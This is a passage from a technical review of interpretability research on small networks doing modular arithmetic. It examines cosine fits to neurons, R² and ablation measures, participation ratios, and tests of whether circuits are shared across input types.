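Swaroop established only that the output weights have the same main frequency as the input weights and that their phase is almost exactly the sum of the two input phases. He did not analyze their shape, but he compared three kinds of network built by hand from perfect waves with random phases, which shows what difference the shape would make on the input and output sides.

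| Input weights | Output weights | Mean contribution to the correct logit, per neuron | Variance | Mean divided by standard deviation | Accuracy, 128 neurons | Accuracy, 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.281 | 74.8% | 97.9% |
| Square | Cosine | 0.203 | 0.459 | 0.299 | 79.7% | 98.5% |
| Square | Square | 0.250 | 0.938 | 0.258 | 65.1% | 93.8% |

For square inputs, a neuron is active only when both square waves are positive. This happens for a quarter of the pairs, and the activation is then 2. Over those pairs, the output cosine at the correct answer averages (2/π)², so the mean contribution is ¼ × 2 × 4/π² = 2/π². For cosine inputs, the mean contribution is 4/(3π²), which is a third smaller.

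The mean boost to the correct answer is a poor guide to accuracy on its own. The network with two square waves has the largest mean but is the least accurate, because its neurons' contributions vary so much. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation ranks the three networks correctly by accuracy. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so by this measure a network with cosine inputs needs about 14% more neurons to match one with square inputs. The 19% of variance that a cosine misses therefore helps a ReLU network, but a modest increase in width can make up for its absence.

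With a squared activation, cosine inputs do better than square inputs, the reverse of the ReLU result. At 128 neurons with cosine outputs, cosine inputs reach 99.97% accuracy and square inputs reach 98.6%. Swaroop suggests that this difference between activations is why square-like weights appear in ReLU networks. The explanation is plausible and fits his finding that the third harmonic was strongest in the ReLU networks, but it doesn't show how training produces the square-like shape.

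He also extracted the frequencies and phases of trained networks and replaced all their weights with ideal waves. The trained networks scored 99.98% on unseen pairs, compared with 99.96% for cosines throughout and 99.92% for square-wave inputs with cosine outputs. The all-cosine version was slightly more accurate than the mixed one, although the real weights are squarer than cosines.

The curve's shape mattered more in worse networks, because a well-trained network has enough margin to answer correctly even with a wrong curve. In networks trained with 30% of their labels randomized, cosine replacements scored 94.3% and square inputs 95.8%. In networks that had only just memorized their training data, the scores were 81.0% and 85.2%.

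### A subtraction transformer that needs the small terms

*2 digit subtraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes in more detail the subtraction transformer mentioned earlier. The transformer receives two numbers from 0 to 99 and predicts the sign of their difference, then its size. The numbers don't wrap around, so pure waves are not an obvious solution. Of the four attention heads, one attends to the larger number, another attends to the smaller, and the other two seem to do little.

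The author plotted what these two heads add to each neuron's preactivation and found a straight-line trend plus waves at three frequencies (33, 39 and 48 cycles per 100 numbers). Each main peak in the spectrum had two smaller peaks, which the author calls "feet", at the neighbouring frequencies. Feet appear when a wave's amplitude slowly rises and falls over the range, because multiplying a fast wave by a slow one shifts some of its power to frequencies on either side.

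A formula with the line, the three frequencies and the feet explained about 97% of the variability. In the replacement test described earlier, these fits nearly doubled the loss. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of wrong answers rose more than fivefold, from 0.06% to 0.32%. Leaving out the feet raised the loss more than tenfold and lowered accuracy substantially. A researcher who fitted only the main peaks would have treated the feet as part of the residual.

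The feet are not necessary in every description, though. The author later fitted the complete preactivations with a line and waves of one frequency per neuron. The author fitted only one ordering of the two numbers and copied the values across for the other, because the heads swap roles when the larger number changes place. This simpler formula had a lower loss than the first, 0.0222 instead of 0.0341, and an accuracy of 99.92%. Whether a small term matters thus depends on which quantity the researcher fits and over which inputs.

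The author modelled each neuron's activation after ReLU as a linear part plus products of waves in the two numbers. Replacing the real activations with this model reduced accuracy to 19.79% and raised the loss to 2.496. When the author increased the product terms beyond their fitted size, accuracy recovered to 98.79% and the loss fell to 0.091.

Least squares had already chosen the amplitude with the smallest squared error, so increasing the amplitude must have lowered R². The larger amplitude still worked far better in the network. The model probably left out smaller terms that push the output in the same direction as the products, and enlarging the products made up for the omission. The author was not fully satisfied with the explanation of this step either.

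### Testing the residual

The reason R² can mislead is clearest in the formula for the logits. Let rᵢ(a, b) be the part of neuron i's activation that the fit misses, and let vᵢ(c) be its output weight to answer c. Replacing every neuron in the last hidden layer with its fit changes the score of c by

−Σ vᵢ(c) rᵢ(a, b).

R² uses the squared residuals averaged over all pairs, so errors of the same size count equally wherever they occur and whatever their sign. In the logits, the output weights determine how much each error counts, and errors in different neurons can add up or cancel. An error also matters more for pairs where the correct answer has only a small lead, such as opposite pairs in a pizza.

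The same formula shows why a residual can be harmless. Errors with unrelated patterns largely cancel in a wide layer, and some errors fall in directions that the output weights barely use. McCracken and colleagues could replace whole layers in many networks and keep 100% accuracy, so harmless residuals are common, at least as measured by accuracy. Other parts of the activations can even increase the loss. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss fell when they kept only the waves of a + b.

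To decide between these possibilities, a researcher can replace the neurons with their fits, then restore the residual, and compare the loss as well as the accuracy. If the loss is the same with the fits as with the real values, the residual contributes nothing measurable on those inputs. If the loss rises with the fits and falls again when the residual is restored, the network uses something the formula misses. It is better to replace all the neurons of one frequency together, because a coordinated wave that matters across 128 neurons may have no visible effect when only one is replaced.

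Restoring the whole residual must reproduce the original network exactly, so that step mainly checks for mistakes in the experiment. It is more informative to restore only the wave at twice the main frequency, then only the remainder, and see which part lowers the loss. A useful control is to add back a shuffled residual, which has the same variance but assigns the values to the wrong pairs of operands. If the real residual lowers the loss and the shuffled one doesn't, the residual's pattern matters, not just its variance.

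The main model of Yip and colleagues would be a good place to try this. Their account predicts that removing the second waves would reduce the correct answer's lead most for pairs that are opposite at a key frequency, and that restoring those waves alone would bring back most of the lead.

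## How much a fitted neuron contributes to the output

R² for a preactivation doesn't depend on the neuron's outgoing weights. Setting them all to zero would eliminate the neuron's effect on the output but leave R² unchanged.

### Counting the neurons a layer uses

Sager and colleagues measured how unevenly ordinary training distributes this influence. They trained networks for modulus 31 with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and held out 40% of the 961 pairs for testing. They define a neuron's credit as the length of the gradient for its incoming weights, which is the signal it learns from, and found that credit is very uneven under ordinary training. Their alternative, credit equalization, rescales the gradients in the first hidden layer, without changing their directions, so that every neuron receives the same credit.

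To measure how evenly the layer spreads its outgoing weights, they take the norm aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights (the length of the weight vector) and compute the participation ratio over the layer's n neurons:

PR = (Σ aⱼ)² / (n Σ aⱼ²).

Suppose four neurons have norms of 4, 4, 1 and 1. The norms sum to 10 and their squares to 34, so PR = 100/(4 × 34), or 0.74. Multiplying PR by the number of neurons, n, gives an effective number of neurons, here 2.9. Four equal norms would give 4, and a single nonzero norm would give 1.

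| Quantity compared across neurons | Standard training: PR (effective neurons) | Equalized credit: PR (effective neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of outgoing weights | 0.60 (154) | 0.99 (254) |
| That norm times the neuron's mean activation | 0.34 (88) | 0.81 (208) |
| Change in the correct logit when the neuron is removed | 0.42 (108) | 0.80 (205) |

About 84 of the standard network's 256 neurons are nearly unused. The effective number of 154 is lower than the remaining 172 because those neurons contribute unequally. Their participation ratio is 0.89, which gives an effective number of about 153. The equalized network has no nearly unused neurons, but its test accuracy is slightly lower, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%.

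The cause is the size of each neuron's gradient relative to its weight decay. In the standard setup, the training method adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales the total to a step of roughly fixed size. If the gradient is small compared with the decay term, the step mostly shrinks the neuron's weights. Sager and colleagues got the same even spread when they left the gradients unchanged and rescaled only the decay term for each neuron.

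Outgoing norms can mislead because scaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor changes the norm but not the network's output. Multiplying the norm by the neuron's mean activation corrects for this, and removing the neuron measures its effect directly. In the standard network, contributions are concentrated in fewer neurons by both measures than by the norms alone.

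The removal measure in the table averages the change in the correct logit over all test pairs, then takes the absolute value of that average. A neuron that raised the correct logit on half the pairs and lowered it equally on the rest would score zero. Cosine neurons do push logits both up and down, as the output weights of McCracken and colleagues' simple neurons showed. Averaging the absolute value of each change avoids this cancellation, and the two kinds of network remain clearly separated, at 0.34 to 0.49 against 0.76 to 0.98.

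Sager and colleagues also deleted all the nearly unused neurons from the standard networks at once. This removed between 75 and 96 neurons, and test accuracy stayed at 99.6%. The neurons were still useful as spare capacity when the researchers retrained the networks on subtraction. Intact networks reached 90% accuracy after 652 epochs on average, while those without the spare neurons took 1,204.

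A neuron can also contribute to the output without being necessary. In a layer of 2,048 neurons trained with equalized credit, nearly all the neurons had similar outgoing norms. Sager and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm on the training pairs, and could delete all but about 171 before test accuracy fell below 95%. When they removed the neurons with the smallest norms first, they had to keep about 1,692. Several counts of the neurons this network uses are therefore defensible, but a count of well-fitted neurons is not.

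### Whether unused neurons are periodic

Sager and colleagues report only an average over the layer, so we don't know whether the 84 nearly unused neurons still follow cosine curves.

For each of these first-layer neurons, the share of its input-weight power at its strongest frequency equals the R² of a degree-one fit over the full grid. This share averaged 0.67 in the standard networks and 0.88 in the equalized ones.

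A mean R² over this layer would give a third of its weight to the 84 unused neurons, which hardly affect the answer. Random lookup tables at p = 31 would have an R² of about 0.17. If the unused neurons were at that level and the other 172 averaged 0.91, the layer's mean would be 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if the unused neurons were perfect cosines and the others averaged 0.50. The first possibility seems more likely, since the equalized networks have no unused neurons and average 0.88, but equalization might also make neurons more periodic.

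In the ReLU networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, the neurons that fit poorly also contributed little to the output. Swaroop scored each neuron's periodicity by dividing its largest Fourier component by the average component. Random weights score 2 or 3, and he called neurons above 7.5 structured. The other neurons had smaller outgoing weights, and silencing them changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

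His networks with a squared activation are a clear exception. About 47% of their 256 neurons were dead, with input weights within 0.0001 of zero, which leaves about 136 live neurons. About 151 neurons passed the periodicity threshold, so at least 15 or so of those were dead. Periodicity scores, like R², do not depend on scale, so a neuron with near-zero weights can pass if those weights form a faint wave. Excluding the dead neurons left accuracy unchanged and raised the correlation between the output phases and the sums of the input phases from 0.94 to above 0.999, so the dead neurons that passed did not follow Gromov's phase rule.

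Neurons that are not periodic can also matter a great deal for some outputs. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on modular addition after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without regularization (methods that discourage overfitting), the networks learned both the rule and the wrong labels. The researchers scored each neuron by the inverse participation ratio of its Fourier components, which is the sum of the squares of each component's share of the power. The reciprocal of this score is the effective number of components in the neuron's weights, just as the participation ratio above gives the effective number of neurons in a layer.

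Deleting the least periodic neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs and left test accuracy high. Deleting the most periodic ones first did the reverse. The non-periodic neurons were storing the wrong labels, but a researcher who measured only test accuracy would have concluded that they did nothing.

Doshi and colleagues also found that neurons' contributions can change while their periodicity hardly does. They added batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's activation and multiplies it by a learned factor. The distribution of periodicity scores was about the same with and without it. But the learned factors were small for non-periodic neurons and large for periodic ones, so the memorizing neurons contributed less to the output without becoming more like cosines.

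### Setting a neuron to zero or to its mean

Removing a neuron usually means setting its activation to zero, which can greatly exaggerate its importance. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 9 to 11 with a mean of 10. Setting it to zero removes the constant 10 as well as the small variation around it. The constant carries no information about a or b, so a bias in the next layer could supply it instead. Setting the activation to its mean keeps the constant and removes only the variation.

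Sager and colleagues encountered this problem with AdamW, a training method that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The layer looked evenly used when measured by outgoing norms, with a participation ratio of 0.91, but the removal measure averaged only 0.36 at the end of training and the activation-weighted measure averaged 0.41. Over the last 30,000 epochs, these measures fluctuated between 0.02 and 0.77, although the networks remained accurate.

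The explanation was that 20 to 50 neurons had become active on every input and added a constant to the logits. Zero ablation removed that constant, so the measured effect was large. Replacing these neurons' activations with their means changed test accuracy by at most 0.003. When the researchers excluded these neurons and subtracted the constant part of every other neuron's activation, the activation-weighted participation ratio rose to 0.88.

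Mean ablation pairs more naturally with R², because R² also measures variation around the mean. But it has its own weakness when a neuron is usually inactive. If a neuron outputs 0 on three quarters of the inputs and 4 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value the next layer never receives from it in normal operation.

ReLU doesn't change an always-active neuron's values, so a degree-one fit could be perfect both before and after ReLU. But such a neuron creates no wave in a + b, so it can't help pick out the sum unless a later layer combines its waves. It is also unknown whether the always-active neurons in these networks were periodic.

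### Right answers with much of the variance unexplained

Conversely, a formula with a modest R² for the logits can still give all the right answers. Sager and colleagues fitted the logits with clock terms, which depend only on a + b − c. These terms explained just 57% of the variance in the standard networks and 42% in the equalized ones. Yet when the researchers fitted them on the training pairs alone, the fitted function had its highest score at the correct answer for every held-out pair.

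The network's answer is the one with the largest logit, whereas R² depends on the squared errors in all 31 logits. If a formula gives the correct answer a lead of L and the other 30 answers equal scores, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.18L, because just one score differs from the rest. With an R² of 0.57, the residuals then have a standard deviation of about 0.15L. A wrong answer can win only if its residual exceeds the correct answer's by L. If the residuals were independent and normally distributed, this would happen for fewer than one input pair in 10,000, or about one in 100 with an R² of 0.42. A network can therefore answer almost perfectly even when the formula leaves half the variance of its logits unexplained.

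However, the fitted function's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. A function of a + b − c treats every pair alike, so it is either right on all pairs or wrong on all. With all 15 frequencies available, least squares averages the training logits at each distance from the correct answer. In a network with perfect training accuracy, the correct answer has the highest logit on every training pair, so it also has the highest average. The fitted function will then be right on every held-out pair too. It would score perfectly even if it were fitted to a network that had memorized its training pairs and failed every held-out one.

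The 57% and 42% are more informative, because a network's logits could depend on a and b in many other ways. They also don't track how well the curves fit individual neurons, since the equalized networks had more periodic first-layer neurons but a lower R² on the logits. In layers of 2,048 neurons, the equalized networks had the higher R², at 90% compared with 66% for the standard ones. One would expect this if much of the unexplained variance in narrower networks comes from unwanted terms that don't fully cancel, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

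Sager and colleagues also compared the residuals of standard networks that had different starting weights. The residuals correlated at only 0.235, and the researchers saw little evidence of a second computation common to all the networks. The correlation may partly reflect the training pairs, which were the same for every network.

### Removing frequencies, with a random control

Sager and colleagues tested whether the networks depend on the waves in their input weights by removing frequencies from those weights and running the networks again. This affects every step of the computation, unlike Nanda and colleagues' ablations of the final logits.

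They ranked the 15 frequencies by total power in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed the strongest k. As a control, they did the same with k frequencies chosen at random, averaging over 20 draws for each network.

| Change to the input weights | 2 frequencies | 6 frequencies | 10 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: keep the strongest | 23% | 86% | 100% |
| Standard: keep random ones | 10% | 40% | 76% |
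| Standard: remove the strongest | 83% | 19% | 2% |
| Standard: remove random ones | 94% | 62% | 27% |
| Equalized: keep the strongest | 14% | 69% | 93% |
| Equalized: keep random ones | 10% | 43% | 80% |
| Equalized: remove the strongest | 91% | 46% | 10% |
| Equalized: remove random ones | 94% | 71% | 32% |

(The percentages are test accuracy, and guessing would give about 3%.)

The random control is needed because removing any six frequencies damages the network. In the standard networks, accuracy falls to 19% without the six strongest frequencies and to 62% without six random ones, so only part of the damage is specific to the strongest. The gap is smaller in the equalized networks because they spread their dependence over more frequencies.

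The ranking used only incoming weights, so it could have ranked a frequency highly even if its neurons had tiny outgoing weights and contributed little to the output. The strongest frequencies still mattered more than random ones in every network, for every k from 2 to 14. This is good evidence that the networks rely on those frequencies, but it doesn't identify which neurons the output depends on, because the filter changes every neuron at once.

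### The Fourier fraction

A single score for a whole layer can include neurons that contribute nothing to the output. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) use the Fourier fraction, the share of the variance in a layer's activations that depends only on a + b. To calculate it, they average each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum and subtract the neuron's overall mean. They then add up the remaining variance over all the neurons and divide it by the neurons' total variance.

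If R²ⱼ is the share of neuron j's variance that a function of a + b can explain, then

Fourier fraction = Σ Var(hⱼ) R²ⱼ / Σ Var(hⱼ).

It is an average R² in which neurons with large activations count more. This is closer to measuring how much neurons contribute to the output than an unweighted average is, but it still ignores the output weights.

Low Fourier fractions are normal even in networks that add well. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons for modulus 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, while the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to only 0.12. The idealized ReLU neuron from earlier, with two equal cosines in its preactivation, has a fraction of 0.114, so a layer made entirely of such neurons would have about the same fraction as the trained networks. The fraction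 is low because most of each neuron's variance lies in waves of a alone, b alone or a − b. With a squared activation, the same neuron would have a fraction of 0.4.

The fraction can also rise without the layer gaining any new information. For example, if a layer has two neurons whose activations vary as cos(w(a + b)) and 3 cos(wa), their variances are 0.5 and 4.5, so the fraction is 0.1. If the second neuron's activation shrinks to cos(wa), the fraction rises to 0.5. The span of the activations (everything their weighted sums can produce) is unchanged, because tripling the second neuron's output weight would undo the shrinkage.

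One of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's proofs relies on this effect. The starting network they construct includes "helper" neurons whose output weights are zero and whose activations contain no function of a + b. In the proof's idealized training run, weight decay shrinks these neurons, which causes much of the rise in the Fourier fraction even though the helpers never affect a prediction.

They therefore pair the fraction with a separate test of what the features can support. At intervals during training, they fit new output weights to the activations, using only the training pairs, and measure how accurately these weights answer the held-out pairs. The refitted weights are never put into the network. In all 20 runs, the refitted weights first reached 90% accuracy at update 6,500, while the networks' own output weights reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. For at least 3,000 updates,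 then, the hidden neurons carried enough information to answer most held-out pairs, but the networks' own outputs had not yet reached 90% accuracy.

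## One neuron as evidence for a circuit shared between two kinds of input

In *Assign and Add*, Brady Exoo, Alberto Bietti and John Sous trained a small transformer to add both numbers that it reads directly and numbers that it first has to look up. They argue that the same circuit does the adding in each case. One figure shows neuron 70 beside Gromov's formula. The figure is evidence about that neuron's shape, and other measurements support the claim that the circuit is shared.

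### Two ways to give the operands

The network adds modulo 59. A typical input sets c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, followed by the sum b + 19, so the answer is 36. Either operand, or both, can be one of 12 variables. The researchers kept about 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. During training, they also kept some variables out of the first operand position and others out of the second. The trained network scored over 98% on every type of sum, with 99.4% on a set of held-out pairs and 99.6% on variables in unfamiliar positions.

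The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The first attention layer copies each variable's identity to the assigned number that follows it, and copies the identities of the two operands to the answer position. The second uses these identities to find the operands' assigned numbers and copies information from them to the answer position. When the operands are plain numbers, it copies from the operands themselves. In both cases, the neurons should receive f(a) + f(b), where f(a) is the vector that the second attention layer copies from the number a.

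In a model with only one layer of neurons, sums of variables and sums of numbers almost have to pass through the same layer. The claim that they share a circuit is therefore interesting only if it means that the same neurons respond to the same operands in the same way.

### What neuron 70 shows

In its main text, *Assign and Add* presents neuron 70's near-perfect match with Gromov's pattern at frequency 11 as confirmation of the known mechanism, but its appendix presents the match only as suggestive evidence. The paper gives no R² for neuron 70 and no fits for the other 511 neurons. It analyzes a single training run, although the researchers expect other runs to give the same result. The ICML 2026 conference listing has the same abstract, and there seems to be no later version that adds the missing R² and fits.

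A visual match at this frequency is a weak test of shape. Eleven cycles over 59 numbers leave about five points per cycle, too few to tell a cosine from a triangle wave by eye. A second wave like those in the main model of Yip and colleagues, which has the same modulus and number of neurons, would also be hard to see. If neuron 70 behaves like the neurons in that model, its residual should contain a wave of frequency 22 with about a fifth of the main amplitude.

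The formula gives each operand its own phase. If the neurons receive f(a) + f(b), both operands use the same lookup table, so the two phases must be equal. Comparing the fitted phases would therefore have tested the researchers' account of what the neurons receive. A high R² can't test that account when the two phases are fitted separately.

The figure also can't show that the network relies on neuron 70, since nobody removed the neuron or changed its values. It can't show that two kinds of input share a circuit either, because that requires comparing preactivations for both kinds, and the figure contains only one set.

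### Where the evidence for sharing comes from

Exoo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the neurons' actual input vector and f(a) + f(b). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. The values were very close to 1, and much higher than with shuffled operands. The researchers also compared the input vectors of sequences with the same sum and of sequences with different sums. Sequences that had the same sum in different forms, such as 3 + 4 and two variables set to 3 and 4, had very similar vectors.

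This is the best evidence in the paper. A neuron's value depends only on its input, so if the two forms produced identical vectors, every neuron would respond identically to both, and no curve fitting would be needed to show that they share a circuit. The shuffled and mismatched comparisons matter because all the similarities could be high simply because every input vector contains a large common part, such as the embedding of the equals sign.

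Cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths, but that is harmless here. The network has no biases or normalization, so doubling the input vector doubles every logit and leaves the answer unchanged. A more serious problem is that the measure averages over all directions, while a neuron may respond to only a few. Suppose frequency 11 accounts for 2% of the vector's squared length, and that variables shift the phase at this frequency by 60 degrees. The similarity would be

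0.98 + 0.02 × cos 60° = 0.99.

A histogram would show this as a near-perfect match, but every neuron that uses only frequency 11 would receive waves that are off by a sixth of a cycle.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which try to read the model's answer from weighted sums of its internal values. The probes failed on values from before the layer of neurons and succeeded on values from after it. The failure follows almost entirely from the form of the input. A linear probe on f(a) + f(b) gives each candidate c a score of the form g(a, c) + g(b, c). For a fixed a, the answer a + b takes every value once as b varies, and so does a + b + 1. The same is true with b fixed. The two answers therefore get the same average score over all pairs, so the correct one can't always score higher. The probes confirm that the neurons combine the two inputs, but a probe would also succeed if one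 set of neurons added numbers and another set added variables. To test whether the circuit is shared, the researchers would have to train a probe on numbers and then apply it unchanged to variables.

Finally, they fed f(a) + f(b) directly into the neurons and read the answer from the neurons' output. This isolated subnetwork was right on all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%), so the neurons can add on their own, including on pairs that never appeared in training. But the subnetwork never receives a variable, so this result supports a shared circuit only in combination with the cosine similarities.

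The course of training also gives some support for a shared circuit. Accuracy on plain numbers rose during the first 5,000 steps. Accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, just as the attention layers began to find the assigned numbers. A second set of adding neurons would probably not have formed in 100 steps when the first took thousands. The network still failed completely when the variable b came second, and its accuracy on those sums improved only after step 14,500, as its attention to b improved. Both delays seem to come from trouble finding the operands rather than adding them.

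### Fitting on numbers and scoring on variables

A direct test of whether one neuron is shared would apply the cosine fit from one kind of input to the other. A researcher would run the network on all pairs as plain numbers and fit the neuron's frequency, amplitudes, phases and mean. The researcher would then run the same pairs as variables and, without refitting, calculate R² between the neuron's new values and the original curve.

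To see why freezing matters, suppose that numbers give the neuron a preactivation of cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β), and that variables give the same curve with both phases shifted by δ. Separate fits to the two conditions would each have an R² of 1. With frozen parameters, the mean squared error for one operand is the mean square of cos x − cos(x + δ), which is

½ + ½ − cos δ = 1 − cos δ.

The two operands together give twice this error, and the neuron's variance is 1, so

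R² = 1 − 2(1 − cos δ) = 2 cos δ − 1.

The shift also multiplies the neuron's average support for the correct answer by cos 2δ. This is because the useful wave in its activation has the phase α + β, which moves by 2δ, while the output weights stay the same.

| Phase shift δ | R², separate fits | R², frozen parameters | Support for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10° | 1 | 0.97 | 94% |
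| 30° | 1 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 45° | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 60° | 1 | 0 | −50% |
| 90° | 1 | −1 | −100% |

A frozen-parameter R² of 0.73 would mean here that the neuron had lost half of its usefulness, though the same value would be respectable for many fits. Squared correlation would be a poor substitute because it equals 1 at a shift of 180 degrees, where the neuron fires exactly where it used to be silent.

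A neuron can have a low score and still contribute to the right answer. If the phase for a moves forward by 60 degrees and the phase for b moves back by 60, R² is 0, but α + β is unchanged and so is the useful wave. R² is also 0 if the neuron's values halve, yet halving every neuron's values would not change this network's answers. Anyone who uses the test should therefore also refit the curve on variables and report how the amplitudes and phases changed.

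It would also help to compare the neuron's values in the two conditions directly, without a formula, because a neuron can respond identically to numbers and variables without following a cosine. If the direct comparison gives a high R² and the frozen curve gives a low one, the problem is with the formula rather than the claim of sharing.

In this network a phase shift seems unlikely, because the second attention layer applies the same matrix to the same number vectors in both conditions. A leak is more plausible, since a sequence with variables can contain other assigned numbers. Suppose 10% of the attention goes to an irrelevant number and the operands get 45% each instead of 50%. If the copied vectors are of equal length and unrelated, the cosine similarity is 0.99, about the same as in the shifted-phase example, but the frozen-parameter R² is 0.96 instead of the 0 in that example. A cosine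 similarity of about 0.99 is therefore compatible both with a neuron that hardly changes and with one that works against the right answer.

### Swapping values between conditions

Even a perfect frozen-parameter R² doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron when it adds variables. A researcher can test this by running the network on one sequence with variables and one with numbers, copying neurons' values from the second run into the first, and checking whether the first run's answer changes to match the copied values.

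Swapping all 512 neurons would prove little. The logits depend almost entirely on the neurons' activations, so the answer would change to that of the number sequence regardless of what the neurons were doing before the swap. Using number inputs to find a subset of neurons that the answer depends on, and then swapping only those, would be more informative. Suppose the variables add up to 20 and the numbers to 7. If the subset is used for both kinds of input, the swap replaces the signal for 20 with one for 7, so the answer should change to 7. If other neurons add the variables, the signal for 20 remains and competes with the signal for 7. When both sequences have the same operands, the swap should leave the logits nearly unchanged. Swapping a single neuron, such as neuron 70, would rarely change the answer, so the researcher would have to measure small shifts in the logits over many pairs.

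Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran tests of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding modulo 12 directly.

For each task, they located the part of the model's internal state that carries the result, then swapped it between tasks. When they put the state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. When they put the state from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in over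 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and never gave the name of a month.

They also trained probes on addition prompts to read cosines and sines of the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and reused the probes on the other tasks without refitting. When they used the probes to set these waves to the values for a different sum, the model's answers changed to the matching month, weekday or hour. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, and they concede that these waves alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

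Feucht and colleagues selected neurons in layer 18 by how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the directions carrying the result. They divided the length of that part by the vector's full length and kept neurons with a ratio above 0.4. A random vector would have a ratio of about 0.06, assuming 16 such directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions. They found 28 such neurons for addition, including all but one of the neurons selected for the other tasks. Setting the 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting every other neuron in the layer to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

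However, many of the 28 neurons behave differently on the two tasks. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum varies with the starting point and the other with the number of steps. On plain addition, both sums respond to both operands in all 28. If a researcher fitted a curve to one of these sums on addition prompts and froze the parameters, it would probably fit poorly on months. The neurons would still be shared in the sense that both tasks depend on them.

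### Choosing which neurons to show

*Assign and Add* doesn't explain how the researchers chose neuron 70. If they picked it because it looked good, the figure shows only that at least one of the 512 neurons matches. Even a random choice would be weak evidence. If 5% of the neurons matched, a random pick would match one time in 20, so at the 95% confidence level one match rules out only proportions below 5%, or about 26 neurons. If ten randomly chosen neurons all matched, the limit would rise to 74%.

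He and colleagues displayed the first 10 of their 512 neurons. This is close to a random choice because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and the choice matters less because they also have a result for the whole layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoided having to choose individual neurons by comparing whole groups of them across hundreds of networks.

The neurons outside the figure may not be cosines. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, the neuron starts out active, becomes inactive on every input during training and then stops changing, with its power spread equally over all frequencies. At p = 59, a single frequency would explain only 1/29 of the variance of such a neuron, or about 3%. That network has only one neuron, so the example doesn't predict how often this happens in a layer of 512. In *Assign and Add*, most neurons that affect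 the answer are probably roughly periodic, given the accuracy of the isolated subnetwork and the results from similar networks. A histogram of R² over all 512 neurons would show how many are well fit by a cosine.

Other recent papers also show individual neurons, but give more evidence about the rest of the network. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that multiplies modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). They sorted the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with 165 and looked for waves within each class. Their example, neuron 102, has the same frequencies in the classes for divisors 3 and 5, along the part of the structure the two classes share. They take this as visual evidence that the network reuses its representations.

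This is also a claim about sharing, and the plots have the same limitation as two separate cosine fits. They show only the relative strength of each frequency, so they would look the same even if the phases differed between the classes.

Chen and colleagues also fitted the logits with the terms that their account predicts. R² ranged from 71%, for products of two numbers that share no factor with 165, to 99%, for a class with two members. The 99% is less impressive than it looks because, with two candidates, a single term fits perfectly whenever the right answer leads by a constant amount. The researchers write that their evidence is "only correlational" and leave a full account of the neurons to future work.

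Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, give much more support for their heat maps of individual neurons. Their diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, receives pictures of two letters that stand for numbers from 0 to 22 and draws the letter for their sum. The heat maps are in the appendix, and the main analysis measures how the power in whole layers is divided among frequencies. In the version with one fixed picture per letter, four of the 11 frequencies dominate.

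Just before the activation function, waves in a single operand have largely disappeared, and products of waves in the two operands dominate. A degree-one fit would therefore explain little of these preactivations, but it fits the first-layer neurons of McCracken and colleagues' transformers very well, so a typical neuron from one architecture can be a poor guide to neurons in another.

Kim and colleagues then projected the layer's values onto directions associated with the correct picture. The product terms that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 87% to 96% of the variance at the four main frequencies, and at most 1% at the other seven. The low values serve as a control because they show that the procedure doesn't produce a good fit at every frequency.

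In a version with 256 pictures per letter, they also replaced the unfinished result with a wrong letter partway through the 50 steps of drawing, blurred by the right amount of noise for that step. The model could correct the letter if the replacement came early, but never from step 20 onwards. Around the point where correction failed, the power in the layer spread from the main frequencies to the rest. The timing of this change predicted the point of failure with an R² of 0.84 across several moduli and two sets of characters.

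But the power also spread out when the researchers inserted the correct letter, which the model recovered more than 90% of the time at every step. So the spread seems to mark a stage of drawing, whether or not there is an error to correct. To show that the waves correct the error, the researchers would have to remove them from the layer during the early steps and see whether the model still replaces the wrong letter.

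## Cosine fits to neurons in a pretrained language model

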